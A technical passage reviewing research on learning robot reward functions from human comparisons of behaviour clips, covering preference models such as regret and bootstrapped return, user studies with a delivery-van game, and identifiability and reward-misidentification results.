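- **Regret** is $\sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$. Each term measures how much the agent gave up by not taking the best action available. Less regret is better, so the model uses regret with a minus sign as its score.
- **Change in expected return** is $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$. It measures how much better or worse things stand after the clip than before it, including any reward collected on the way.
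- **Bootstrapped return** is $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$. There is no star on this $V$ because it is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed regret as an alternative to partial return in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes these two as the mainstream models. Marklund and Van Roy proposed bootstrapped return, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses in the formula above.

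Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the second, the car is already in trouble when the clip starts but escapes with a scrape. They give no numbers, so suppose that a scrape has a reward of −1, a crash −4 and everything else 0. Suppose also that the crash in the first clip is unavoidable by the time the clip ends, and that the driver in the second could not have done better than a scrape.

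In a third clip, a driver with a clear road steers towards the wall for no reason. This gives the car an even chance of crashing, so the decision lowers the expected return by 2, but the car happens to skid clear.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
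| Skids clear by luck | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the viewer judges the car's prospects correctly. Under partial return, the viewer has a 0.73 probability of preferring the car that is about to crash over the one that escapes, because the crash comes after the clip ends. The probability of preferring the escape is 0.98 under regret or change in expected return, and 0.95 under bootstrapped return. If the viewer wrongly believes that the car will brake by itself, the bootstrapped return of the first clip rises from −4 to 0, and the probability of preferring that clip is again 0.73.

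Comparing the escape with the lucky skid separates regret from change in expected return. A person who judges by regret prefers the escape with a probability of 0.88, because that driver made no mistakes. A person who judges by change in expected return is indifferent, because neither car is worse off than its starting position allowed. A person who judges by either partial return or bootstrapped return prefers the lucky skid with a probability of 0.73, because that car has no scrape.

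Where nothing depends on chance, regret and change in expected return always agree. Each action then leads to one known next state, so $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$. Putting this into the formula for regret makes all the values between the first state and the last cancel, leaving

$$V^*(s_0) - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_T),$$

which is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The starting value also cancels if both clips begin in the same state, and then bootstrapped return makes the same predictions too, provided the person's estimates are right. If both clips also run to the end of the task, there is no future left to estimate and partial return agrees with the rest.

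*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes experiments in which simulated judges compare whole trajectories by total reward. The researchers avoided short clips because Knox and colleagues had found that regret predicts people's choices between such clips better than partial return does.

A person's reward function determines whether they care about motion or outcome. These scores only describe how the person gets from the reward function to a choice, but which score applies affects how an engineer should read that choice. For example, an owner might want tea on the table and not mind how it gets there. In one clip, the kitchen robot carries the cup towards the table, and in another it carries the cup away, but the cup doesn't reach the table in either. Partial return again predicts a tie. Under each of the other scores, the owner should prefer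 the clip where the robot approaches the table, so a preference purely about the outcome looks like a preference for moving in a certain direction.

### The delivery van

To find out which score fits people best, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The van gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the run. It loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. It loses 1 more for a roadblock and gains 1 for a coin. The coins never disappear, but a van that keeps collecting one can at best offset the points it loses by moving. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would usually be hard to work out.

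Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person learned the rules by driving the van through practice maps, where rewards were in dollars and the stated aim was to make as much money as possible. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", but the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. After removing people who failed a test of the rules or who preferred to hit a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

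Because the researchers had chosen the reward function, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check which predicted the answers better. They compared the two by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better and a model that always predicts fifty-fifty has a loss of 0.69. On answers the researchers had not used to set the scale of the rewards, partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret had a loss of 0.57.

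Both models improve modestly on chance. Partial return's loss of 0.62 corresponds to giving people's answers a typical probability of about 0.54, and regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.57. Neither loss could have reached zero, because every "same" answer adds at least 0.69 however good the model is. Still, regret improved on chance by 0.12 and partial return by only 0.07, so a model that accounts for the future can explain more of people's answers than partial return does.

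Knox and colleagues also tested directly whether a clip's first and last states affect people's preferences. They used pairs with the same difference in partial return. In these pairs, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. There should have been no such correlation if people had counted only the money earned during the clip.

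This test uses the value at the end minus the value at the start, so it does not rule out that people looked only at where the van ended up. Knox and colleagues also considered that possibility, using a score that adds the final value to the partial return and ignores the start. Reward functions learned with regret did as well as those learned with this score or better. This is some evidence that the starting state matters, but it is less direct than the evidence that people look beyond partial return.

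The choice of score mattered most in practice when there were few answers. When Knox and colleagues split the data into sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, a van trained with the regret model drove near-optimally more often than one trained with the partial return model. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. Partial return's success depended on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it produced driving worse than choosing moves at random.

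The experiment may have taught people to think about the future. They had just spent several minutes driving the van towards its destination, under instructions to make as much money as possible. Someone who has practised this will naturally notice whether the van in a clip is getting closer to its destination. The result is strong evidence that partial return does not fully explain the choices of judges who know the task, but weaker evidence about judges who have only read a sentence or two. Nothing in the van's world happens by chance, so regret and change in expected return are the same thing there, and we can't tell from the result whether people were judging the van's decisions or just the position it had reached.

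### How the question changes the answer

If people can judge the same clip in several ways, an engineer might be able to ask them to judge it in a particular way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught everyone the same reward function and left it unchanged, so any change in their answers should come from how they used it.

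In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and a control group saw only the clips. Nobody told people to use the numbers, but the answers in the first two groups moved towards the score each group was shown. An engineer couldn't do this in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

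In the second experiment, people learned to calculate one of the scores and practised using it to choose between clips. Both groups again moved towards the score they had learned, but the wording of the question also changed, so the training may explain only part of the shift. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then repeated the training with new people and had them judge a different game, in which a spaceship tries to reach the Earth. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not.

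The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was too tiring, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted partial return.

Changing only the question had smaller effects. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Another group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage partial return and shifted answers slightly but significantly in that direction. The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage regret but had no significant effect.

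For the last experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel is a good gamble when the van is far from its destination and a bad one when it is close, so a good decision can now turn out badly. This separates regret from change in expected return. To encourage people to judge by change in expected return, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither this question nor the one about decision-making shifted answers significantly towards the measure it was meant to encourage. The question about which path to start with instead shifted them significantly towards regret.

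| What the researchers changed | Intended score | People (changed / control) | Shift towards that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Displayed the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
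| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | None |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, small (p < 0.05) |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant |
| Question, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significant |
| Question, with random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significant |

In all but the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. Each person gave about fifty answers, and the statistical tests compare individual answers even though one person's answers are likely to resemble each other. A single unusual judge could therefore account for a good part of a small effect. The null results are equally uncertain, because groups this small could easily miss a modest effect of wording.

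A shift in the answers also didn't guarantee a better reward function. People trained in partial return gave answers that fitted it well, but the reward functions learned from those answers were poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return not always being identifiable, which means that even unlimited answers may not determine the right behaviour. In the other experiments, reward learning mostly improved when the researchers fitted the answers with the score they had encouraged people to use, even in some cases where the shift was not significant.

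Asking people "which do you prefer?" leaves them to decide what to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting different kinds of answer. In their lottery example, people who judge results will tell a program that winning is better than losing, while people who judge decisions will tell it not to buy a ticket. The program can learn more from both kinds of answer than from either alone, as long as each answer is labelled by kind.

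### Which future the viewer imagines

Judging clips by regret is hard because a person has to know the best action in every state. Few people who can recognise a bad chess move can name the best one. Someone watching a robot fumble with a cup may also be imagining what this robot will do next, rather than what a perfect robot would do.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, describe a training method that assumes judges think in this way. They place their preference model between partial return and regret. For a clip of $L$ steps, the score is

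$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\hat Q$ is the viewer's estimate of the reward that the current agent will earn from the last step onwards. The estimate can be wrong by up to some amount $\nu$. This is close to bootstrapped return, but here the viewer is trying to predict the agent on the screen. Bootstrapped return allows the viewer to imagine any future at all.

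The method adjusts the agent directly, without fitting a reward function. The program shows the same pair of clips to judges many times and works out the difference in score from how often they choose each one. If 40 out of 50 choose the first clip, for example, the difference is $\log(40/10)$, or about 1.39. The program then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference.

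Assmus and colleagues use their model to work out how long clips should be. Suppose that judges can watch $N$ steps of behaviour in total. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the error in the program's estimate of how well the agent is doing is no more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{L \ln(2/\delta) / N}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

Longer clips increase the first term because they mean fewer comparisons, and they shrink the second because they leave the viewer less to guess. With a discount factor of 0.99, the viewer's guess counts at 96% of its full weight in a five-step clip and at 61% in a fifty-step one, but the first term is about three times as large for the fifty-step clip as for the five-step one. The best length is therefore somewhere in the middle, and it increases with the judges' budget.

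Experiments with simulated robots matched this prediction. On a running task, Assmus and colleagues tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps and found that longer clips became the better choice as the budget increased. They also compared their method with three others on three robot tasks. On the longest version of each task, their method did best with at least one of the clip lengths they tried.

A program, rather than people, judged all of these clips, using the task's real reward. In place of a viewer's guess about the future, it used the reward the agent actually went on to receive. It also answered each question fifty times, which would be expensive with people. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people judge the way the model assumes, but they don't test whether people do.

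*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that earlier regret-based methods wrongly treat every clip as the work of an ideal agent. It instead measures regret as the gap between what the best agent could expect to achieve and what the agent that made the clip achieves. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a language model's unfinished work by imagining how it will continue, and may reverse their preference if they expect it to go badly.

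The human data so far don't show whether people imagine a perfect agent, the agent they are watching or something else. Knox and colleagues calculated every value assuming perfect driving, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return for later work. An experimenter could test this by showing one group a van making several good turns and another group the same van hitting several sheep, then showing both groups the same clip of it approaching a junction. The two groups should give the same answers if people imagine perfect driving, but the second group should like the clip less if people are predicting what this particular van will do.

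### Judging robots that can be clumsy

The delivery van is useful for studying how people judge value, but not how they judge motion, because it jumps from square to square and can't move jerkily or smoothly. Ways of driving it differ only in route. The judges had also learned what every square was worth, whereas an owner comparing clips of a kitchen robot hasn't been told how many dollars to deduct for a wobble. The engineer is asking partly to find that out.

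The human study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total reward displayed above it to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with less reward because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' first experiment, the people judging the van had instead moved towards the number on the screen. The difference may be that they had learned to accept the reward function as the definition of success, while the volunteers could see something in the robot's movement that the reward function left out.

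"Indirect" and "clumsy" are different complaints. A judge who looks ahead may dislike an indirect movement because it wastes time on the way to the goal, and regret can represent that without any change to the reward function. A clumsy movement that reaches the goal on time doesn't waste any. To explain why someone dislikes it, the reward function must include something about motion, whichever of the four scores is used.

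Asking judges for their reasons can help tell the two complaints apart. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* collected 350 comparisons of a simulated vehicle crossing rough ground. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, so neither began in a better position. For each choice, the judge also ticked reasons such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. A single neural network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons, so what it learned about the reasons could also shape its reward estimate.

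Vehicles trained on the task's reward plus this learned one reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of test runs, compared with 67.5% for vehicles trained on the task's reward alone. That comparison measures the benefit of the choices and reasons together, so it does not show how much the reasons contributed. Whatever their effect on performance, the reasons let a judge who picked the smoother and shorter of two paths record whether smoothness or length mattered.

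## Why a goal cannot always be recovered from judgements of clips

When engineers train a robot from comparisons of clips, they infer the person's goal from the person's answers. Written out, the inference goes like this:

1. The person's answers reflect their goal.
2. Each answer depends only on what happens inside the two clips.
3. A reward function that predicts the answers is therefore equivalent to the goal.
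4. So an agent that maximises this reward function will serve the goal.

Two reward functions can be equivalent without being identical. If an owner cares only about getting tea, a delivered cup can earn 1 point or 10 without changing the best behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers who want the best behaviour need only learn a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. A problem arises when two reward functions fit all the answers equally well but recommend different behaviour.

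The answers reflect the goal only loosely. An owner may care a hundred times more about getting tea than about how smoothly the robot moves, but few short clips show the tea arriving, so most of the answers will reflect the weaker preference for smooth movement. The answers may also reflect false beliefs about what the robot can do.

### Judges who count only what happens in the clip

Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of answers may fail to determine the best behaviour, even if people add up the rewards inside each clip, as the standard formula assumes.

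Their simplest example adds a constant to the reward. Suppose the kitchen robot gets −1 for every step until it puts the cup on the table, which ends the run. Any ten-step clip from before that point sums to −10. If we change the reward to +1 per step, any such clip sums to 10. The difference between two such clips is 0 under both rewards, so the predicted answers are the same. In general, adding $c$ to every step adds $cL$ to the sums of both clips of length $L$, and the formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. But the change reverses which behaviour is best. Under the original reward, delivering the tea in 20 steps scores −20 and wandering about for 100 steps scores −100. Under the new one, they score 20 and 100, so the robot should avoid the table for as long as it can.

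One solution is to make every run the same length. If every run lasts 100 steps and the robot gets 0 for each step after the delivery, the robot that delivers promptly still scores −20 and the wanderer −100. Adding 2 to every step, including the idle ones, changes the scores to 180 and 100, so prompt delivery still wins by 80. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, commonly use runs of fixed length. A fixed length suits a robot that is learning to run, but is less natural for a job that ends when the robot finishes it.

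Another remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the run, and to fix the reward for the idle steps at 0. If the robot puts the cup down on the fourth step of a ten-step clip, the rewards sum to −4 under the original reward of −1 per step, compared with −10 for a clip in which it never puts the cup down. With +1 per step, the sums are 4 and 10. The two reward functions predict opposite preferences, so people's choices can distinguish between them.

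Skalse and colleagues proved that if people follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, their comparisons of clips determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment. This is consistent with the constant-shift example because the theorem allows clips of any length, including an empty one. Under the formula, people would choose a step worth −1 over an empty clip 27% of the time and a step worth +1 73% of the time, but it is hard to imagine asking a real judge to make that comparison.

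Risk causes a different problem. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that loses 10 half the time. If the gamble wins 11 the rest of the time, it is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If it wins only 9, it is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. Someone who judges single outcomes without error will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the agent can't learn from these rankings whether to gamble.

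Surprisingly, people's mistakes can help to recover the goal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose less consistently when the gap in reward is small, so their error rate shows how big the gap is. With all the rewards divided by ten, people should choose playing safe over losing 73% of the time, and winning over playing safe 75% of the time if the prize is 1.1 or 71% if it is 0.9. A program could work out from these rates whether the prize outweighs the loss. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones.

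They also stress that this result relies on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Reliably telling 75% from 71% takes about a thousand answers to the same question. With the original rewards, people would choose wrongly about once in 60,000 times for a prize of 11 and once in 8,000 for a prize of 9, so the program would need far more answers to tell the two apart. If people make mistakes because their attention wanders, the program cannot infer the size of the gap from the error rate.

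A better remedy is to have people compare the gambles themselves. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons are enough to determine the optimal policies. Marklund and Van Roy note that long clips can also be enough, because a long clip can contain a mixture of outcomes. If the agent can gamble repeatedly, the rewards in a clip with one win and one loss sum to 1 or −1, depending on the prize. Comparing that clip with a clip of two safe choices then shows which prize is the right one.

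That only works if the clip is long enough to show both sides of the trade-off. Knox and colleagues show how to build a task for which clips of any given fixed length are too short. With ten-step clips, for example, a robot might be able to reach the table in one step by climbing over a sleeping dog, for a penalty of 10, or take an eleven-step detour. If each step of the detour carries a penalty of 0.90, the total is 9.90 and the robot should take the detour. If each step carries a penalty of 0.95, the total is 10.45 and the robot should climb over the dog. But a ten-step clip can show at most ten steps of the detour, for a penalty of 9.00 or 9.50, and both look better than climbing over the dog. A judge who makes no mistakes will therefore rank all the clips in the same order in either case. Eleven-step clips would be long enough for this task, but not for one with a twelve-step detour.

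Clips of a single step also reveal nothing about how much the person discounts the future, because the discount factor has no effect on the score of a one-step clip. But the factor can change what a robot should do. If the choice is between 1 point now and 2 points in ten steps, the robot should take the 1 point if the factor is 0.9 and wait if it is 0.99.

Engineers could show people whole runs instead. Some ambiguity about the reward function would remain, but Skalse and colleagues' results imply that it wouldn't affect the best behaviour in the same environment, provided that the noise in people's judgements follows the formula. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* acknowledges that using whole runs makes it harder to determine which part of a run led to the preference.

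### What judgements of regret can identify

In theory, regret avoids all of these failures. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that any reward function that perfectly fits unlimited answers based on regret has the same optimal policies as the person's own reward function. A clip that contains only the best actions has a regret of 0, the lowest possible. The top-ranked clips are therefore exactly those with only the best actions, and they show which actions are best in each state.

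In the gambling example, a person who judges by regret prefers the gamble to playing safe if the prize is 11, even when the clip shows the gamble losing. If the prize is 9, they prefer playing safe, even to a winning gamble. Either way, their answers show what the agent should do. This works whether or not they make mistakes, as long as they choose the clip with less regret more than half the time and choose each clip equally often when the regret is equal.

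Knox and colleagues also compared the two models with limited data, on 100 randomly generated versions of their delivery game. Simulated judges followed either regret or partial return, and the learning program used the same model as the judges. Regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return at every dataset size, with or without noise. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also describes regret as having better identifiability properties.

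The theorem assumes that every possible pair of clips of the chosen length appears infinitely often, and that people can recognise the best action in every state, which they often can't.

The guarantee also covers only the environment in which people gave their answers. Suppose that a robot carrying tea across a rug spills it half the time, and that the owner's reward function gives a spill −4, a dry crossing 0 and going round the rug −1. Crossing averages −2, so the robot should go round. A perverse reward function that swaps the values of a spill and a dry crossing gives the same average. Every action therefore has the same regret under both functions, and judgements of regret can't distinguish them. In a new kitchen with a flatter rug, the robot spills one time in ten. Crossing now averages −0.4 under the owner's function and −3.6 under the perverse one, while going round still scores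 −1, so the robot should cross under the owner's function but go round under the perverse one.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for any data computable from $Q^*$, including regret. If rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, such data can leave the reward function almost unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently. But someone judging single outcomes would have exposed the perverse function at once by preferring the dry floor. Skalse and colleagues also showed that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out something that the other doesn't.

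### Anticipation mistaken for reward

Many training programs assume partial return, even though the human data suggest that people look beyond the end of the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what happens when such a program learns from people who judge by regret. The advantage of an action is

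$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. A program that looks for a number to give each step, so that the sums predict people's answers, will therefore find the advantage. It will then treat the advantage as a reward.

This does no harm if the program learns the advantages exactly. Suppose again that the robot gets −1 per step until it delivers the tea. A step towards the table has an advantage of 0, standing still has −1, and a step away has −2. An agent that maximises the sum of these advantages walks straight to the table, which gives the highest possible total, 0. The robot also learns faster than with the original reward, because it finds out immediately whether each step was good.

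But comparisons of equal-length clips still don't determine the constant. The program might learn the same numbers with 1.5 added, so that a step towards the table earns 1.5, standing still earns 0.5 and a step away earns −0.5. From three steps away, walking to the table earns 4.5 and ends the run, while standing still earns 0.5 per step for ever, so a robot that maximises its total will never deliver the tea. The constant wouldn't matter if the program chose the action with the highest number in each state, because a step towards the table would still score highest.

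Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with simulated judges who went by regret. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of them, the researchers could predict which method would do better from the best available loop, a path that returns the agent to where it started. When the best loop has a positive total, an agent that treats the numbers as rewards will keep going round it. When every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the run, even if the task should continue indefinitely.

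Adding clips that continue past the end of the run brought the highest number in each state closer to its correct value of 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake does less damage than one might expect, which may help explain why the standard method works so well in practice. They still warn against relying on it, because the learned reward often has an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

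*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a more serious failure, in which people judge clips by bootstrapped return and the program learns a reward function that depends only on the state. If each clip is one step long and both clips in a pair start from the same state, then with unlimited answers the learned reward of each state equals its value plus a constant.

The paper's example has three states, which we can picture as a robot making tea in a kitchen. The robot waits about 15 steps before it can put the kettle on. Once the kettle is boiling, which is noisy, the robot can keep it boiling or make tea. After making tea, it goes back to waiting. If tea is worth 20, the rewards are as follows.

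| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Kettle boiling | −1 | 16.8 |
| Tea ready | 20 | 18.9 |

A robot that makes tea as often as possible repeats a cycle of about 17 steps, averaging 1.1 per step in true reward and 2.1 in learned reward. A robot that keeps the kettle boiling for ever averages 16.8 per step in learned reward. Training will therefore favour the second robot, although its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

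Learning the advantage as the reward is fairly safe, but learning the value can be disastrous. The advantage compares the value after an action with the value before it, so a robot that moves into a promising state and out again loses the reward it gained. A reward that depends only on the state can't include this loss, so the robot is rewarded again for every moment it spends in a promising state. Rewarding progress is a common way to speed up training, but it is harmless only if the robot loses the reward when it goes backwards.

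With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value, but even a slight mixture can lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot has to wait 30 steps, and the only error in the learned reward is that a boiling kettle is worth 1 instead of −1. Keeping the kettle boiling earns 1 per step, while making tea earns 21 every 32 steps, or about 0.66 per step, so the robot earns more by never making tea. The example depends on the robot rarely being able to reach the state people want, and easily being able to stay in an unpleasant state that leads there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* argues that many real tasks share these two features, but its theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example.

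### Judges with false beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy show that people with the same goal can judge the same clips differently because they disagree about how the world works. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. In one clip the robot takes a step to the left edge of a grid, and in the other it takes two steps in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the second clip, while someone who believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will prefer the first.

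Suppose a row has seven cells, with the treasure in the last and the robot in the second, and each step has a reward of −1. In the first clip, the robot takes one step left, which leaves the treasure six steps away, or one step away if the row wraps around. In the second, it takes two steps right, which leaves the treasure three steps away. Someone who doesn't think the row wraps gives the clips bootstrapped returns of −7 and −5, excluding the reward for the treasure, and prefers the second clip with a probability of 0.88. Someone who thinks it does wrap gives them −2 and −5 and prefers the first with a probability of 0.95.

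Suppose the person is wrong about how the grid works. The program has a correct model of the grid, but it treats the person's answers as if they were based on the same model. If it interprets those answers as judgements of regret, it will infer that the person likes the left edge for its own sake. The trained robot will then walk into the left wall and stay there.

A model based on bootstrapped return can avoid this by learning both a reward $r$ and the person's estimate $V$ of future reward. The two can be distinguished because a state's reward counts whenever the robot passes through it, while its value counts only if the clip ends there. If people favour clips that end at the left edge but don't care whether the robot passes through it on the way elsewhere, the edge has a high $V$ and no special reward. The engineer can then discard $V$ and train the robot on $r$.

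Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem states when this works. It rests on two axioms:

- Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between endless futures, including uncertain ones.
- The person has some way of imagining how the future will unfold, which may be wrong, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the first clip followed by its imagined future to the second followed by its own. In the long run, these imagined futures don't depend on where the clip ended.

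Then, by the theorem, some pair of functions $(r, V)$ reproduces all of the person's preferences between clips, and the $r$ in any such pair also expresses their preferences between endless futures. The person's beliefs can change $r$ only by a constant, which doesn't matter here because endless futures have no finish for the agent to avoid.

Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid, and one of them wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward function from both sets of answers. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 600 for each of the 25 cells. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the person's expectations then cancelled out.

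Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the program wrongly assumes how people choose. The table shows whether unlimited answers lead to a reward function that matches the person's goal.

| How people choose | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
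| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is therefore the safest assumption of the three, at least for tasks that never end. It fails only when people judge by regret and are wrong about the world. In that case they compare the robot with an ideal that doesn't exist, and none of the three assumptions can correct for it.

The theorem also requires each person to imagine the future the same way after every clip. This would not hold if people predicted what the agent on the screen will do next, because they would expect less from a robot that has just dropped a cup. Their expectations would also rise as the robot improved, so answers from different stages of training would need different versions of $V$. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who revise their beliefs as they watch.

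### Rewards that fit the answers for the wrong reason

Even when people judge exactly as the learning program assumes, a reward function that predicts their answers well can still lead to bad behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A program rather than a person compared every possible pair of 324 whole runs (52,326 comparisons) according to the task's true reward, so neither short clips nor false beliefs can explain the results.

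| Task | New pairs predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward functions also gave the bad robots higher scores than the good ones, so the fault wasn't in the training that followed. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun faster than it had in any of the original runs, exploiting a slight correlation in those runs between speed and reward.

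The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head. A spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth or 20 centimetres behind it should score worse than one at the mouth. But the program had learned to give higher scores the further back the spoon was, so it scored these positions −20 in front, +20 behind and 0 at the mouth. In nearly all the original runs, the spoon had approached from the front, where the learned reward agrees perfectly with the true one, so the comparisons contained almost nothing to correct the error.

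*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this kind of error to a well-known one from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, and agents trained to collect it may instead learn to run right, which is a motion rather than an outcome. Having a person compare short clips would make this confusion more likely, since many clips would show the agent running and few would show it reaching the coin.

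These experiments also weaken the argument that noise helps. Tien and colleagues had a simulated judge make mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, just under 3% of answers. The learned reward predicted preferences between new pairs at least as accurately as one learned from perfect answers, but the robots trained on it performed much worse. The theoretical benefit of noise depends on unlimited data that cover every kind of behaviour, and even more than fifty thousand comparisons of similar runs do not meet that condition.

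Missing information also made results worse. When the reward program had no information about the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% of runs to 4%. It brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs without information about the food, so the task was still possible. In the scratching task, the program received all the relevant positions and forces but still failed to learn what counted as a scratch. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a signal that showed whether the robot had scratched the itch. The simulated judge's preferences depended on that outcome, which the program had previously had to represent in terms of motion.

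People can catch mistakes by judging new behaviour during training, but engineers can't assume that a few more rounds of comparisons will remove them. Once the robot moves the spoon behind the patient's head, a judge can see this and reject it. Judging new behaviour did help Christiano and colleagues' agents. But in a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they sampled ten new runs from the current robot, compared them with each other and with the earlier runs, and updated the reward. The robot still performed badly, even though the learned reward still predicted preferences accurately. They also tried penalising the robot for straying from familiar behaviour, but this made its performance worse.

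### Goals that are themselves movements

Clips work best when the goal is a movement that fits inside them, such as the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot. Judges can see whether the robot achieves the goal instead of guessing whether it will later. They are also unlikely to be misled by false beliefs, because they don't need a theory of what the movement will lead to.

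If the robot can carry on about equally well from wherever a clip ends, all the states in the clips have about the same value. These values cancel when someone compares two clips of equal length, so partial return, regret, change in expected return and bootstrapped return all rank the clips the same way. It then matters little whether people consider what would happen after a clip ends. If the robot performs for a fixed time, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change what it should do.

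Tien and colleagues' results for a simulated running robot fit this explanation, although their judge compared whole runs rather than clips. The robot's true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed, which was one of the reward program's inputs. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored a poor runner above a good one. With 7,140 it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the good runner clearly higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the goal's simplicity. Even a simple movement therefore needs enough comparisons, but adding more helped here, whereas it hadn't fixed the learned rewards for the reaching or scratching robots.

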